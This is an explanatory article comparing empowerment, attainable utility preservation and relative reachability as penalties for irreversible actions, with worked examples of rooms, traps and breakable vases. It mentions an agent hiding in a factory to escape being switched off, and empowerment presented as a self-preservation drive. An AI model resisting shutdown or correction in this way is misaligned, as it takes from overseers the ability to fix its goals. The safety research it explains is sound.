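# How empowerment, attainable utility and reachability score irreversible actions and traps

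## What do the three measures compute, and what counts as irreversible?

Empowerment, attainable utility and reachability are mathematical measures of the options open to an agent, which is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot, a computer program or a player in a board game. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety use them to discourage actions that nobody can undo. They usually compute the agent's options with and without an action, then subtract a multiple of the difference from the agent's reward for its task. The measures agree on many simple cases but disagree on harder ones because their definitions differ.

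Such a penalty is useful because designers often state the goal wrongly. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes the design of an agent as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct it once they see what went wrong. A correction only helps if the agent can still achieve the corrected goal. If a factory robot wrecks expensive equipment while following a faulty reward, a better reward cannot repair the damage. Nobody knows the correct goal in advance, so Turner and colleagues propose that the agent preserve its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals. This assumes that the ability to reach one goal usually rises and falls with the ability to reach others.

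Empowerment is the oldest of the three measures and was not originally meant for safety. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) observed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and proposed a single quantity that any organism or robot could maximise. Before 2018, work on robot learning had used reachability as a safety constraint, requiring that the agent always be able to return to where it started. Applied strictly, that rule would stop a robot from making an omelette, because breaking an egg can't be undone. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) replaced the rule with a penalty that a large enough task reward can outweigh. The same year, Alexander Turner introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP) in a blog post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which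 starts from people's ability to achieve their goals and uses the agent's own ability as a simpler stand-in. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises AUP and adjusts the strength of the penalty while the agent runs. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites relative reachability as a precedent for sorting the commands that AI agents send to other software by how reversible they are.

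### States, actions and one-way steps

All three measures apply to a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions whose outcomes may be random. For example, a household robot might work in a hall, a kitchen and a study, with a cellar underneath. Its state is the room it is in. From any upstairs room, it can go to either of the other two, go down to the cellar, or wait. Each action has a transition probability for each state it might lead to. If the robot's wheels slip one time in ten, trying to move from the hall to the kitchen succeeds with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot in the hall with probability 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, the rest of the example assumes that the wheels never slip.

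Waiting is this robot's no-op, or do-nothing action, which Krakovna and colleagues define as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. AUP compares what followed from the agent's action with what would have followed had it waited. A discount factor γ, at most 1, multiplies value once for every step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 three steps away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 now.

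Now suppose the cellar door locks behind the robot and has no handle on the inside. The step down is then a one-way transition, a step after which the agent can no longer reach the state before it. The cellar is an absorbing state, one that no action can leave. If there were a second cellar room behind the first and the robot could move back and forth between them, neither room would be absorbing. Together they would form a closed region, a set of states that the agent can enter but never leave, even if there is much to do inside it. A trap is an absorbing state or closed region whose entry destroys options the agent had before. Every one-way transition leads into a closed region, because the states the agent can still reach afterwards exclude at least the one it came from. The number of other states it loses varies widely.

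When outcomes are random, an attempt to undo an action may succeed only some of the time. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) calls an environment strongly connected if, from any state, some policy (a rule for choosing actions) has a non-zero chance of reaching any other state. An environment where a robot arm can push an object out of its own reach is not strongly connected. A non-zero chance may still be very small, so work on automated planning separates weak reversibility, where an attempt to undo the action may succeed, from strong reversibility, where a plan ensures that it does. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) adds the cost of undoing the action, because a yes-or-no answer is not always enough to judge safety. Reachability, as defined below, replaces these categories with a number.

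Everyday talk of irreversibility also conflates being unable to return with having few options left. An agent can have few options and still be free to return. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) computed empowerment over three moves for every state of a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. The values corresponded to a range of roughly 5 to 16 distinguishable outcomes. Corners generally scored low and the centre high, although a taxi in a corner can drive out again.

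In the Box environment, a small test world that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent must push a box aside to reach its goal. If it pushes the box to the right, it can push it back later, but it then stands on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting arrangement. If it pushes the box down into a corner, the box stays there permanently. Both pushes make the starting state unreachable, but the corner push puts many more arrangements out of reach. A penalty on lost options therefore scores the corner push as worse, while a penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the starting state treats both pushes alike.

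### Empowerment

Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that an agent's next n actions can carry about the state that results. Klyubin and colleagues took the idea from the theory of communication. Treat the sequence of actions as a message, the world as a noisy telephone line, and the state n steps later as what comes out at the far end. The capacity of a line is the most information that gets through when the sender uses it in the best possible way. Hence

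Emp(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; S′)

Here s is the present state, S′ is the state after n steps, and p is a probability distribution over sequences of actions. I is mutual information, which measures how much, on average, we can learn from S′ about the actions that led to it. The maximum is taken over every p the agent could adopt, whether or not it ever does. Klyubin and colleagues use the agent's sensor reading in place of S′, which gives the same result if the sensor shows the whole state.

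Without randomness, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) describe it in this case as "a mobility or reachability measure" in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. An agent on an open grid with four possible moves has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of one-step empowerment. So does the robot in the hall, which can end its next step in any of four rooms. Each doubling of the number of reachable states adds one bit.

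Noise lowers empowerment. Jung and colleagues interpret empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of successor states, so it is zero if every action has the same outcome. Suppose a robot can choose between two rooms but ends up in the wrong one 10% of the time. Its empowerment is about 0.53 bits, or effectively 1.4 rooms, compared with 1 bit if it always reached the room it chose.

The definition leaves the user to choose the horizon n and what the agent may observe along the way. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the value keeps alternating between odd and even n, so no long-run empowerment exists. In the 2005 version, which is open-loop, the agent fixes all n actions in advance and only the final state counts as the outcome. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based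 Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a closed-loop version, in which each action may depend on the states so far and the whole path counts as the outcome.

Over two steps, the robot in the hall of the house can end in four rooms whether or not the cellar door has a lock, so the endpoint version of empowerment is 2 bits in both cases. The path version is 3.7 bits with the lock, because the robot can take 13 different paths, and 4 bits without it, because the robot can take 16. The trap therefore lowers the path version before the robot has entered it, but doesn't change the endpoint version at this horizon. Neither formula includes a goal, so an option nobody wants adds as much empowerment as one everybody needs.

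### Reachability

Reachability concerns one destination at a time. For two states x and y, Krakovna and colleagues define it as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over chance. If the agent never arrives, N is infinite and γ^N counts as zero. Reachability lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 if the agent is already at y, and falls as y becomes more distant or harder to reach reliably. At γ = 0.9, the kitchen has reachability 0.9 from the hall because it is one certain step away. If the kitchen door stuck on half of all tries and the robot could keep trying, reachability would be about 0.82. If the lock instead either opened on the first try or jammed permanently, with equal probability, reachability would be 0.45.

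At γ = 1 delay costs nothing, and reachability becomes

R(x; y) = max over policies of P(N < ∞)

the best available probability of ever arriving. For any fixed policy the reason is easy to see. Runs that never arrive contribute nothing at any γ below 1, and runs that do arrive contribute an amount that tends to 1 as γ does, which leaves only the probability of arrival. The rest of the proof shows that taking the best policy before or after this limit gives the same answer. The sticking door now scores 1, because the robot gets through eventually, and the jamming lock scores 0.5. Only permanent failure lowers the undiscounted figure.

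The simplest penalty built on this quantity is the unreachability penalty, equal to one minus the reachability of a single baseline state:

d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

In this and the later penalties, s is the present state and s′ is the baseline, the state against which designers measure the loss. The baseline may be the starting state, the result of never acting, or the result of skipping only the last action, and each choice creates different incentives. The maximum penalty is 1, which applies when the agent cannot reach the baseline from the present state. Both pushes in the Box environment incur this maximum, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer one push over the other.

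Krakovna and colleagues' remedy is to look at every state. Relative reachability is a penalty equal to the average loss in reachability over all states, compared with the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ over states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

|S| is the number of states. For each state y, the formula takes the amount by which y has become harder to reach and enters zero if y has become easier. Krakovna and colleagues work it out for a room with two vases. The room has four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Let the baseline have both vases whole, and let the agent break the first. Without discounting, two of the four states are now out of reach, namely "both whole" and "only the second broken", so the penalty is 1/2. With discounting it is (1 + γ)/4, or 0.475 at γ = 0.9. The small difference arises because "only the second broken"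 was a step away to begin with, so its loss counts for 0.9 and not for 1.

### Attainable utility

Attainable utility concerns goals, where reachability concerns destinations. For a given reward function it is the best long-run reward the agent could get from a state if it pursued that function. AUP attaches this quantity to an action. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted total the agent can expect under reward function i if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally for i from then on. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, the stand-in goals over which they measure attainable utility, and Turner and colleagues define

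Penalty(s, a) = Σ over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ is the no-op. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

in which R is the reward for the actual task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Scale(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), the total attainable utility after doing nothing. Dividing by it removes the arbitrary units: doubling every auxiliary reward changes nothing. Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards in their experiments at random, one number between 0 and 1 for each state, so the set held no information about the task or about what people value.

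Suppose the robot in the house has two auxiliary goals, with γ = 0.9. One gives a reward of 1 for every step in the hall, and the other gives 1 for every step in the kitchen. The robot is in the hall and goes to the kitchen instead of waiting. Its attainable utility for the kitchen goal rises from 8.1 to 9, because it arrives one step sooner. For the hall goal it falls from 10 to 9.1. The penalty is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, the scale is 18.1, and the ratio is about 0.10. So a harmless step that the robot can reverse at once still gets a penalty, although the ratio shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1.

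### Losses, gains and a common formula

Relative reachability and attainable utility share a structure, which Krakovna and colleagues write as a weighted sum of differences in value:

d(s; s′) = Σ over x of wₓ × f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

The index x runs over the sources of value the designers choose, Vₓ(s) is the value of state s according to source x, and wₓ is the source's weight. For relative reachability, the sources are the states themselves, each with weight 1/|S|, and Vₓ(s) is the reachability of x from s. For attainable utility, they are the auxiliary reward functions. If there is one reward function per state, which gives 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent can collect each reward at most once per episode, attainable utility becomes reachability. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that the unreachability penalty resembles the case of a single reward function,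 except that the function changes whenever the baseline does.

The function f determines whether a measure counts gains in options as well as losses. The truncated difference, f(d) = max(d, 0), counts only losses, while the absolute difference, f(d) = |d|, counts both. Standard relative reachability uses the truncated difference and AUP uses the absolute one, but Krakovna and colleagues stress that designers can combine either measure with either function. In the house example, truncating AUP would drop the gain for the kitchen goal and halve the raw penalty from 1.8 to 0.9.

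Turner and colleagues defend penalising gains in attainable utility, even though nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to pursue the correct goal. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off to correct it. If the agent does nothing, its attainable utilities fall to zero. If it hides in the factory, they stay high, which counts as a gain over doing nothing. A truncated penalty, which counts only losses, ignores this gain, while an absolute penalty punishes it heavily. However, Krakovna and colleagues observe that an absolute penalty can also hinder the agent from bringing about changes that people want.

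Empowerment does not fit the formula as it stands because it scores a state, whereas AUP and relative reachability score a change against a baseline. An empowerment of 2 bits is therefore not directly comparable to a penalty of 0.475. To compare the measures fairly, one can either turn empowerment into a penalty by taking the drop in empowerment, Emp(s′) − Emp(s), which Krakovna and colleagues mention as a possibility, or turn attainable utility into a score for a single state.

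*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* supplies that score. Give every state an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1, and average the attainable utility over all such reward functions. The raw average has two defects. It includes the reward of the present state, over which the agent has no control, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A normalised version removes both:

average attainable utility(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

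V(s) is the attainable utility of s for the random reward function R, and E averages over reward functions. An agent in an absorbing state can only receive that state's reward, so the state scores 1/2, the mean of a uniform draw. An agent that can move in one step to either of two states and stay there picks the one with the higher reward, so it scores 2/3, the expected maximum of two uniform draws. With k such states the score is k/(k + 1), so the robot in the hall scores 4/5.

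The same paper proves that if an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, their scores differ by at most 1 − γ. A larger drop therefore means that the agent cannot be certain of undoing its step in a single move.

Walking from the hall to the kitchen is a useful control case because it destroys nothing. The penalties below use γ = 0.9, one-step empowerment and the two auxiliary goals above.

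| Penalty | Value compared between baseline and present | Difference | Cost of the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Reachability of the baseline state | Truncated | 0.1 |
| Relative reachability | Reachability of every state, averaged | Truncated | 0.025 |
| AUP | Attainable utility for each auxiliary goal, scaled | Absolute | 0.10 |
| Drop in empowerment | Bits of empowerment | Truncated | 0 |
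| Drop in average attainable utility | Average over random rewards, normalised | Truncated | 0 |

The two reachability penalties also fall to zero at γ = 1. The zeros in the last two rows instead occur because the robot's position has become worse for some goals and better for others by equal amounts, and these changes cancel when a measure averages over goals before taking the difference. AUP takes the absolute difference for each goal first, so nothing cancels. The average of the absolute changes can never be smaller than the change in the average.

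## How does each measure score a state that can never be left?

The robot loses little by walking from the hall to the kitchen because it can walk back. An absorbing state, which an agent can never leave, is the opposite extreme. Suppose an agent stands in a hub with doors to three rooms, A, B and C. At each step it can stay in the hub or enter any room, but once inside a room it can never leave. Nothing in this world is random. The agent enters room A.

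From the hub, one action can lead to four different states, so one-step empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In room A every action leads back to room A, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A longer horizon changes neither figure, because the agent always ends in the hub or in one of the rooms. The figures are also the same whether the agent fixes its actions in advance or reacts as it goes. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) shows that these two versions agree when there is no noise. Only the path version, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, grows with the horizon. Over n steps the agent can stay in the hub or enter one of three rooms at any step, so it has 3n + 1 possible paths. Ten steps allow 31 paths, or about 5 bits, but entering room A still reduces the score to 0.

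Without discounting, the agent can reach all four states from the hub but only one from room A. If the hub is the baseline, the agent in room A has lost access to the hub and the other two rooms, so the relative reachability penalty is 3/4. At γ = 0.9, the penalty is (1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.7, because rooms B and C were each one step from the hub. The unreachability penalty is 1 at any discount factor.

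The hub's average attainable utility is the expected maximum of four uniform draws, like that of the hall in the house. The chance that all four fall below x is x⁴, so the expected maximum is

∫₀¹ (1 − x⁴) dx = 1 − 1/5 = 4/5

Room A, like any absorbing state, scores 1/2. Both figures hold at every discount factor below 1, because every state is at most one step from the hub.

The measures diverge further as the number of rooms grows. With 99 rooms, entering one lowers empowerment from 6.6 bits to 0 and the share of reachable states from 100/100 to 1/100. Average attainable utility falls only from 0.99 to 0.5.

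### Why attainable utility does not fall to zero

With four states and random rewards, room A is the best state for a quarter of all reward functions, and under those the agent loses nothing by entering it. Under the other three quarters it loses 0.4 on average, so the overall drop is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. No trap can push the average below 1/2, because even an agent that ignores its goal collects an average reward of 1/2 per step. The largest possible drop is therefore just under 1/2.

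This floor depends on the assumption that rewards in the trap follow the same distribution as rewards elsewhere. Under that assumption, being crushed in a scrapyard and being locked in a well-stocked library have the same average score.

AUP compares the goals one by one, but the same floor affects its penalty. If the no-op is staying in the hub, the discount factor is close to 1 and the auxiliary reward functions are a large random set, the scaled penalty for entering room A is the average loss divided by the average attainable utility in the hub, 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. If the designers supply one auxiliary goal for each state, rewarding only that state, entering the room reduces attainable utility to zero for three of the four goals and leaves it unchanged for the fourth. The scaled penalty then approaches 0.75, the same as undiscounted relative reachability. With either set of goals, the agent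 is penalized only on entry, because every action inside the room has the same result as doing nothing.

### Ending the episode

Training usually divides an agent's experience into episodes, and many tasks end the episode when the agent reaches its goal. The agent then collects no further reward of any kind, so ending the episode is equivalent to entering an absorbing state where every auxiliary reward is zero. AUP scores this state very differently from room A.

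In the small grid worlds that Turner and colleagues use, reaching the goal pays 1 and ends the episode. All the auxiliary Q-values are then zero, so each term |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| equals Qᵢ(s, ∅). Their sum is the scale term itself, and the scaled penalty is exactly 1 whatever the auxiliary functions are. The agent's reward for finishing is

1 − λ × Scale(s)/Scale(s) = 1 − λ

Doing nothing incurs no penalty, so an agent with λ above 1 never ends the episode by reaching the goal. At Turner and colleagues' default of λ = 0.67, the agent still gains 0.33 by reaching it.

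The same calculation gives a different threshold for room A. If entering the room gives a single reward of 1, the agent's net reward under random auxiliary rewards is 1 − 0.375λ, which stays positive until λ reaches about 2.67. At λ = 2, for example, the agent would lock itself in room A for a reward of 1 but refuse to complete a harmless task for the same reward. The task gets the larger penalty because the designers made the episode end at the goal cell, even though reaching that cell need not destroy anything and, outside the simulation, they could give the agent another task.

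*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) distinguishes the end of an ordinary episode, after which the environment resets whether the agent succeeded or failed, from a mortal agent's terminal state. Within the agent's own model of the world, nothing can continue after that state, and no outside reset rescues the agent. The paper adds that this finality is relative to the agent, since someone else might still repair it.

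An ending can even raise empowerment if it triggers a reset. In the taxi simulation by Jung and colleagues, delivering a passenger ends the episode and puts the taxi back in the centre of the grid with a new passenger waiting. This gives the taxi an additional way to change its situation, so three-step empowerment rises at the destination and up to two steps away from it. Before comparing how the measures score an ending, designers need to decide whether it leads to a reset, to a state with ordinary rewards or to nothing.

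### Corridors and sealed wings

A state can have zero empowerment without being a trap. If room C were replaced with a moving walkway of three cells, it would carry the agent forward whatever it did and then return it to the hub. In the first cell, empowerment is zero over one, two or three steps, because each horizon has only one possible outcome. Over four steps it is back to 2 bits, because the agent loses its influence for only three steps and doesn't permanently lose any options.

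A trap can also have high empowerment. Suppose room C is replaced with a sealed wing of eight rooms, where the agent can stay put or move to any other room in the wing in one step, but can never return to the hub. One-step empowerment inside the wing is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, one bit more than in the hub, even though an agent that enters the wing can no longer reach the hub, room A or room B.

The table compares the three moves and shows gains as negative drops. The reachability columns use no discounting, and average attainable utility uses a discount factor approaching 1.

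| The agent enters | Drop in one-step empowerment | Chance of returning to the hub | Relative reachability penalty | Drop in average attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An absorbing room | 2 bits | 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| The moving walkway | 2 bits | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The sealed wing | −1 bit | 0 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

One-step empowerment gives the absorbing room and the walkway the same score, and it scores the sealed wing above the hub. Undiscounted reachability correctly distinguishes the walkway from the wing, because the agent can always return from the walkway and never from the wing. Discounting makes this distinction less sharp. At γ = 0.9, the walkway gets an unreachability penalty of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27 even though the agent can return from it.

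Average attainable utility also changes in the right direction in all three cases. It is 11/12 in the hub, from which the agent can reach all eleven states, and 8/9 in the wing, where it is the expected maximum of eight draws. The loss is small because the best of eight rooms is usually almost as good as the best of eleven states. As the wing grows, only the unreachability penalty stays at 1. The relative reachability penalty shrinks, as does the loss in attainable utility, and for a sealed wing of 1,000 rooms it is 3/1,003, or about 0.003, even though the agent still can't leave.

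### Traps beyond the horizon

A longer horizon corrects the empowerment score for the sealed wing. Over two steps, an agent in the hub can end in any of the eleven states, which gives it 3.46 bits of empowerment, while an agent in the wing still has 3 bits. Entering the wing therefore lowers empowerment by 0.46 bits. In a world without randomness where the agent can always wait, entering any trap lowers empowerment if the horizon is long enough, because the agent can reach fewer states.

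But n-step empowerment does not depend on what happens after step n. Suppose the third door opens onto a river. The current carries the agent one cell downstream at every step, and the agent can choose only which of four lanes it moves into. The fifth step takes it over a waterfall into a pool with no exit. At the top of the river, empowerment is 2 bits for every horizon from one to four steps, the same as on an endless river, but at five steps it drops to 0. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) state this limit in *Keep Your Options Open*, where they say that the measure detects only those features of the environment that the agent's actions can reach within the horizon. Undiscounted reachability has no such cut-off, so it counts the hub as lost as soon as the agent enters the river.

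Attainable utility falls between the two, because a discount factor reduces the weight of distant steps, but not to zero. At γ = 0.9, the top of the river has an average attainable utility of 0.60, compared with 0.80 for an endless river. The four steps of free choice account for 34% of the weight, and the pool accounts for the rest. If the waterfall were 31 steps away, the score would be 0.79, almost the same as for the endless river.

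The zero at five steps is also flawed, because it leaves out four steps during which the agent had real choices. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) objects on similar grounds that endpoint empowerment misses an agent's possible ability to maximise a reward on the way independently of a later one. Counting paths gives 4⁴ = 256 paths, or 8 bits, at the fifth step. This total stays the same for every longer horizon, whereas an endless river would add 2 bits per step.

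Designers can't always use a very long horizon, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with its length, and four actions over fifteen steps already make about a billion sequences. Salge and colleagues therefore estimate empowerment in deterministic worlds from a random sample of sequences, which can miss states that few sequences reach. The horizon also changes which harmless places score well. In grid worlds with two areas joined by a door, *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) finds high values in the middle of each area as well as at the door when the horizon is short. When the horizon is longer, the high values follow the door's position.

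### Empowerment as a drive away from death

Work on empowerment often presents it as a motive for survival. In *Empowerment — an Introduction*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) equate zero empowerment with the agent's death and conclude that maximising empowerment provides "a natural drive for death aversion". Jung and colleagues call absorbing states "dead" states. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) propose empowerment as a stand-in for self-preservation. They argue that a robot needs no separate penalty for being destroyed, because a breakdown already reduces its empowerment.

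The hub supports this claim in the simplest case. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment stays in the hub, at 2 bits, and never enters an absorbing room. A physical simulation by Klyubin and colleagues also supports it. In the simulation, a cart carries a hinged pole, and the agent can push the cart left or right. Ten-step empowerment, computed from the pole's final angle, drops abruptly to zero before the pole lands, once it leans past a critical angle, because no sequence of ten pushes can then stop it falling. An agent that moves greedily towards higher empowerment balances the pole, although nobody gave it that goal.

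Empowerment is less useful as a warning at the edge of a trap. Jung and colleagues calculate it for a world with three states, one of them absorbing. In the state next to the trap, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it into the trap. By five steps, 31 of the 32 action sequences end in the trap, yet empowerment still corresponds to two distinct outcomes, as it did at one step. This is because empowerment is a maximum over ways of acting, so the single sequence that avoids the trap counts in full. In the hub, all of the agent's 2 bits come from the doors to the three traps, and a hub with no doors would score 0. Salge and Polani accept that an agent might prefer a clifftop because it could jump, even though it would not. Noise changes this, since an agent that might slip has less control near the edge.

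Several of their examples resemble the walkway. A robot following a person avoided a narrow passage between them because the passage would have restricted its movement. A computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game would not follow the player through narrow corridors until its designers also rewarded it for influencing what the player perceives. In another simulation, a safety mechanism switches the robot off whenever a person comes close, which reduces its empowerment to zero. The shutdown, like the corridors, is not a trap, because the person can end it by stepping away.

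The sealed wing produces the opposite error. A greedy agent with a one-step horizon would leave the hub for the wing's extra bit of empowerment and could never come back, while one with a two-step horizon would stay in the hub.

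## How does each measure score a partial loss, and does it depend on how states are described?

An agent that breaks a vase permanently loses some options but keeps the rest, unlike one that enters an absorbing state, so a useful penalty should depend on how much the agent has lost. But as Krakovna and colleagues point out, the unreachability penalty is at its maximum of 1 whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. If the baseline is the starting state, the first break incurs the whole penalty and the other ninety-nine add nothing. If the baseline is the result of skipping only the last action, each separate break incurs a penalty of 1, but so does sweeping all hundred vases off a shelf in one movement.

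On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, described what was missing as degrees of reversibility, such as the difference between a box against a wall and a box in a corner. In the Box environment, agents she and her colleagues trained with the unreachability penalty pushed the box into the corner.

### Three vases

Suppose an agent is in a room with three whole vases. At each step it can break one or wait, and it can never mend one. The room has 2³ = 8 states. With k vases whole, the agent can reach 2ᵏ states, because it can break or spare each of them. As it breaks the vases one by one, the number of reachable states falls from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1.

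With a horizon of at least three steps, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states, so it falls from 3 bits to 2, then 1, then 0 with each break. Undiscounted relative reachability divides the number of states lost by the total of 8, so the three breaks score 4/8, 2/8 and 1/8 when each is compared with the room just before it. Krakovna and colleagues use the same calculation for a room with two vases and get 1/2 and 1/4.

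With a discount factor close to 1, average attainable utility is again the expected maximum of one uniform draw per reachable state. It therefore falls from 8/9 to 4/5, then to 2/3 and then to 1/2, in drops of 4/45, 2/15 and 1/6.

The designers could instead supply one auxiliary goal per vase, each giving a reward of 1 for every step on which that vase is whole. Breaking a vase then reduces attainable utility to zero for its goal and leaves the other two unchanged, so the average loss is 1/3 each time. The scaled version of AUP divides by the attainable utility the agent has at the time, so the first break scores 1/3, the second 1/2 and the third 1.

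| Measure | First break | Second break | Third break | All three in one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, against the state just before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop in empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Relative reachability | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Drop in average attainable utility | 0.089 | 0.133 | 0.167 | 0.389 |
| Average loss over one goal per vase | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
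| AUP with the same goals, scaled | 0.333 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The pattern across each row affects what an agent does. Suppose each break opens a shortcut worth a fixed reward, and the agent receives that reward minus the unweighted penalty. With a constant penalty, the agent breaks every vase if each shortcut is worth more than 1/3 and none if it is worth less.

Under relative reachability, each further broken vase adds a smaller penalty. If each break gives the agent a shortcut worth 0.3, breaking one vase (0.3 − 0.5) or two (0.6 − 0.75) isn't worthwhile, but breaking all three is (0.9 − 0.875). An agent that plans ahead therefore breaks all the vases or none. If somebody else has already broken the first vase, the agent breaks the other two. Under average attainable utility, each further break adds a larger penalty, so an agent with shortcuts worth 0.15 each breaks two vases and leaves the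 last intact.

The scaled version of AUP also penalizes breaking the vases one by one more than knocking them all over at once. The total penalty is 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or about 1.83, in the first case and 1 in the second. The other magnitude-sensitive measures in the table give the same total either way.

### A hundred vases

With a hundred vases, the differences become very large. The table compares three amounts of damage with the undamaged room, using a horizon of at least a hundred steps for empowerment.

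| Measure | 1 broken | 90 broken | 100 broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0.5 | just under 1 | just under 1 |
| Drop in empowerment | 1 bit | 90 bits | 100 bits |
| Drop in average attainable utility | about 10⁻³⁰ | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Average loss over one goal per vase | 0.01 | 0.9 | 1 |

Relative reachability was meant to fix the insensitivity to magnitude, but it penalizes breaking a hundred vases only twice as much as breaking one. The eleventh break adds just 1/2,048 to the penalty, because the formula always divides by the total number of states, including those that were already out of reach. Dividing by the number of states reachable from the baseline instead would give each separate break a penalty of 1/2.

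Average attainable utility has the opposite problem. An agent that can still choose among 1,024 arrangements of the last ten vases can almost always find one with a reward close to 1, so the measure records very little loss from breaking the other ninety. This happens because each arrangement of the room gets its own independent reward. If each random reward function instead averaged a separate random value for each vase, every break would lower the score by the same amount, which is 1/18 in the room with three vases.

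Which of these patterns is right depends on the kind of object. A constant penalty for each loss suits a hundred ordinary vases that people value separately, and a growing penalty suits the last few members of a species. A shrinking penalty could suit a set of chairs that is of little use once one is missing. The formulas don't determine which case applies, so designers have to choose a measure, or a set of goals, whose pattern matches how people value the objects.

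### Losses that take time to undo

A broken vase might also be mendable. Krakovna discussed this case on AXRP: discounted reachability still counts a loss, because the states with a whole vase are further away than they would be if the agent had walked around it. If returning to the baseline takes n certain steps, the discounted unreachability penalty is

1 − γⁿ

At γ = 0.99, if returning takes ten steps, the penalty is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096. It rises to 0.63 for 100 steps and 0.993 for 500, which is almost the same as for never returning. Without discounting, the penalty is zero in all three cases. A designer therefore has to choose between a penalty that ignores delay and one that treats a long enough delay almost like a permanent loss.

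Attainable utility gives the same figures if the goal is to get a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is whole. After the break, the agent gets no reward for n steps and then the same reward as before, so it loses a fraction 1 − γⁿ of the discounted reward it could have had.

Empowerment instead has a sharp threshold. Suppose mending takes ten steps and the agent's sensor shows only whether the vase is whole. With a horizon of nine steps, breaking the vase reduces empowerment from 1 bit to 0, the same loss as if mending were impossible. With a horizon of ten steps, the agent can again choose between a whole vase and a broken one, so the loss is zero.

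Krakovna and colleagues note that discounted relative reachability counts the time needed to put something right but ignores the reward an agent would have to give up on the way. If the agent could replace the vase in one step by spending its whole budget, the formula would count only the one step. They suggest adding a term for such losses.

### When no state ever recurs

All these calculations assume that the agent could in principle return to an earlier state. A designer can remove that possibility by including a clock in the state description. The robot that walks from the hall to the kitchen and back is then in a new state, "in the hall at 12:02", and can never return to "in the hall at 12:00". The physical world is similar, because air molecules and dust never return to exactly the same arrangement.

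The unreachability penalty becomes useless when the state description includes a clock. Measured against the starting state, the penalty is always 1, even if the agent does nothing, because the agent can't return to an earlier time. Measured against the state that waiting would have produced, it is 1 for any action that has an effect, because the clock has moved on by the time the agent could undo that effect.

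Relative reachability works much better if the baseline shows the same time as the present state. Take a room with one vase and a clock that runs for 100 ticks, which gives 200 states. If the vase breaks at the first tick, the agent can no longer reach the 100 states in which the vase is whole, so the penalty is 1/2, the same as without the clock. The penalty for walking between rooms in the house with no lock on the cellar door is only 1/400, because from the next tick onwards the robot can be in any of the four rooms whichever way it moved. The clock does introduce one distortion. The penalty for breaking the vase halfway through is only 1/4, because half of the states are already in the past.

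Adding the clock doesn't change endpoint empowerment, because the agent's actions can't affect the clock. Its effect on attainable utility depends on the goals. If a goal rewards an intact vase equally at every tick, the clock makes no difference. If the designers draw a separate random reward for every combination of vase state and tick, high and low rewards largely cancel out over time. Breaking the vase then lowers average attainable utility by about 0.03 per tick over 100 ticks and about 0.003 over 10,000, compared with 0.167 without the clock.

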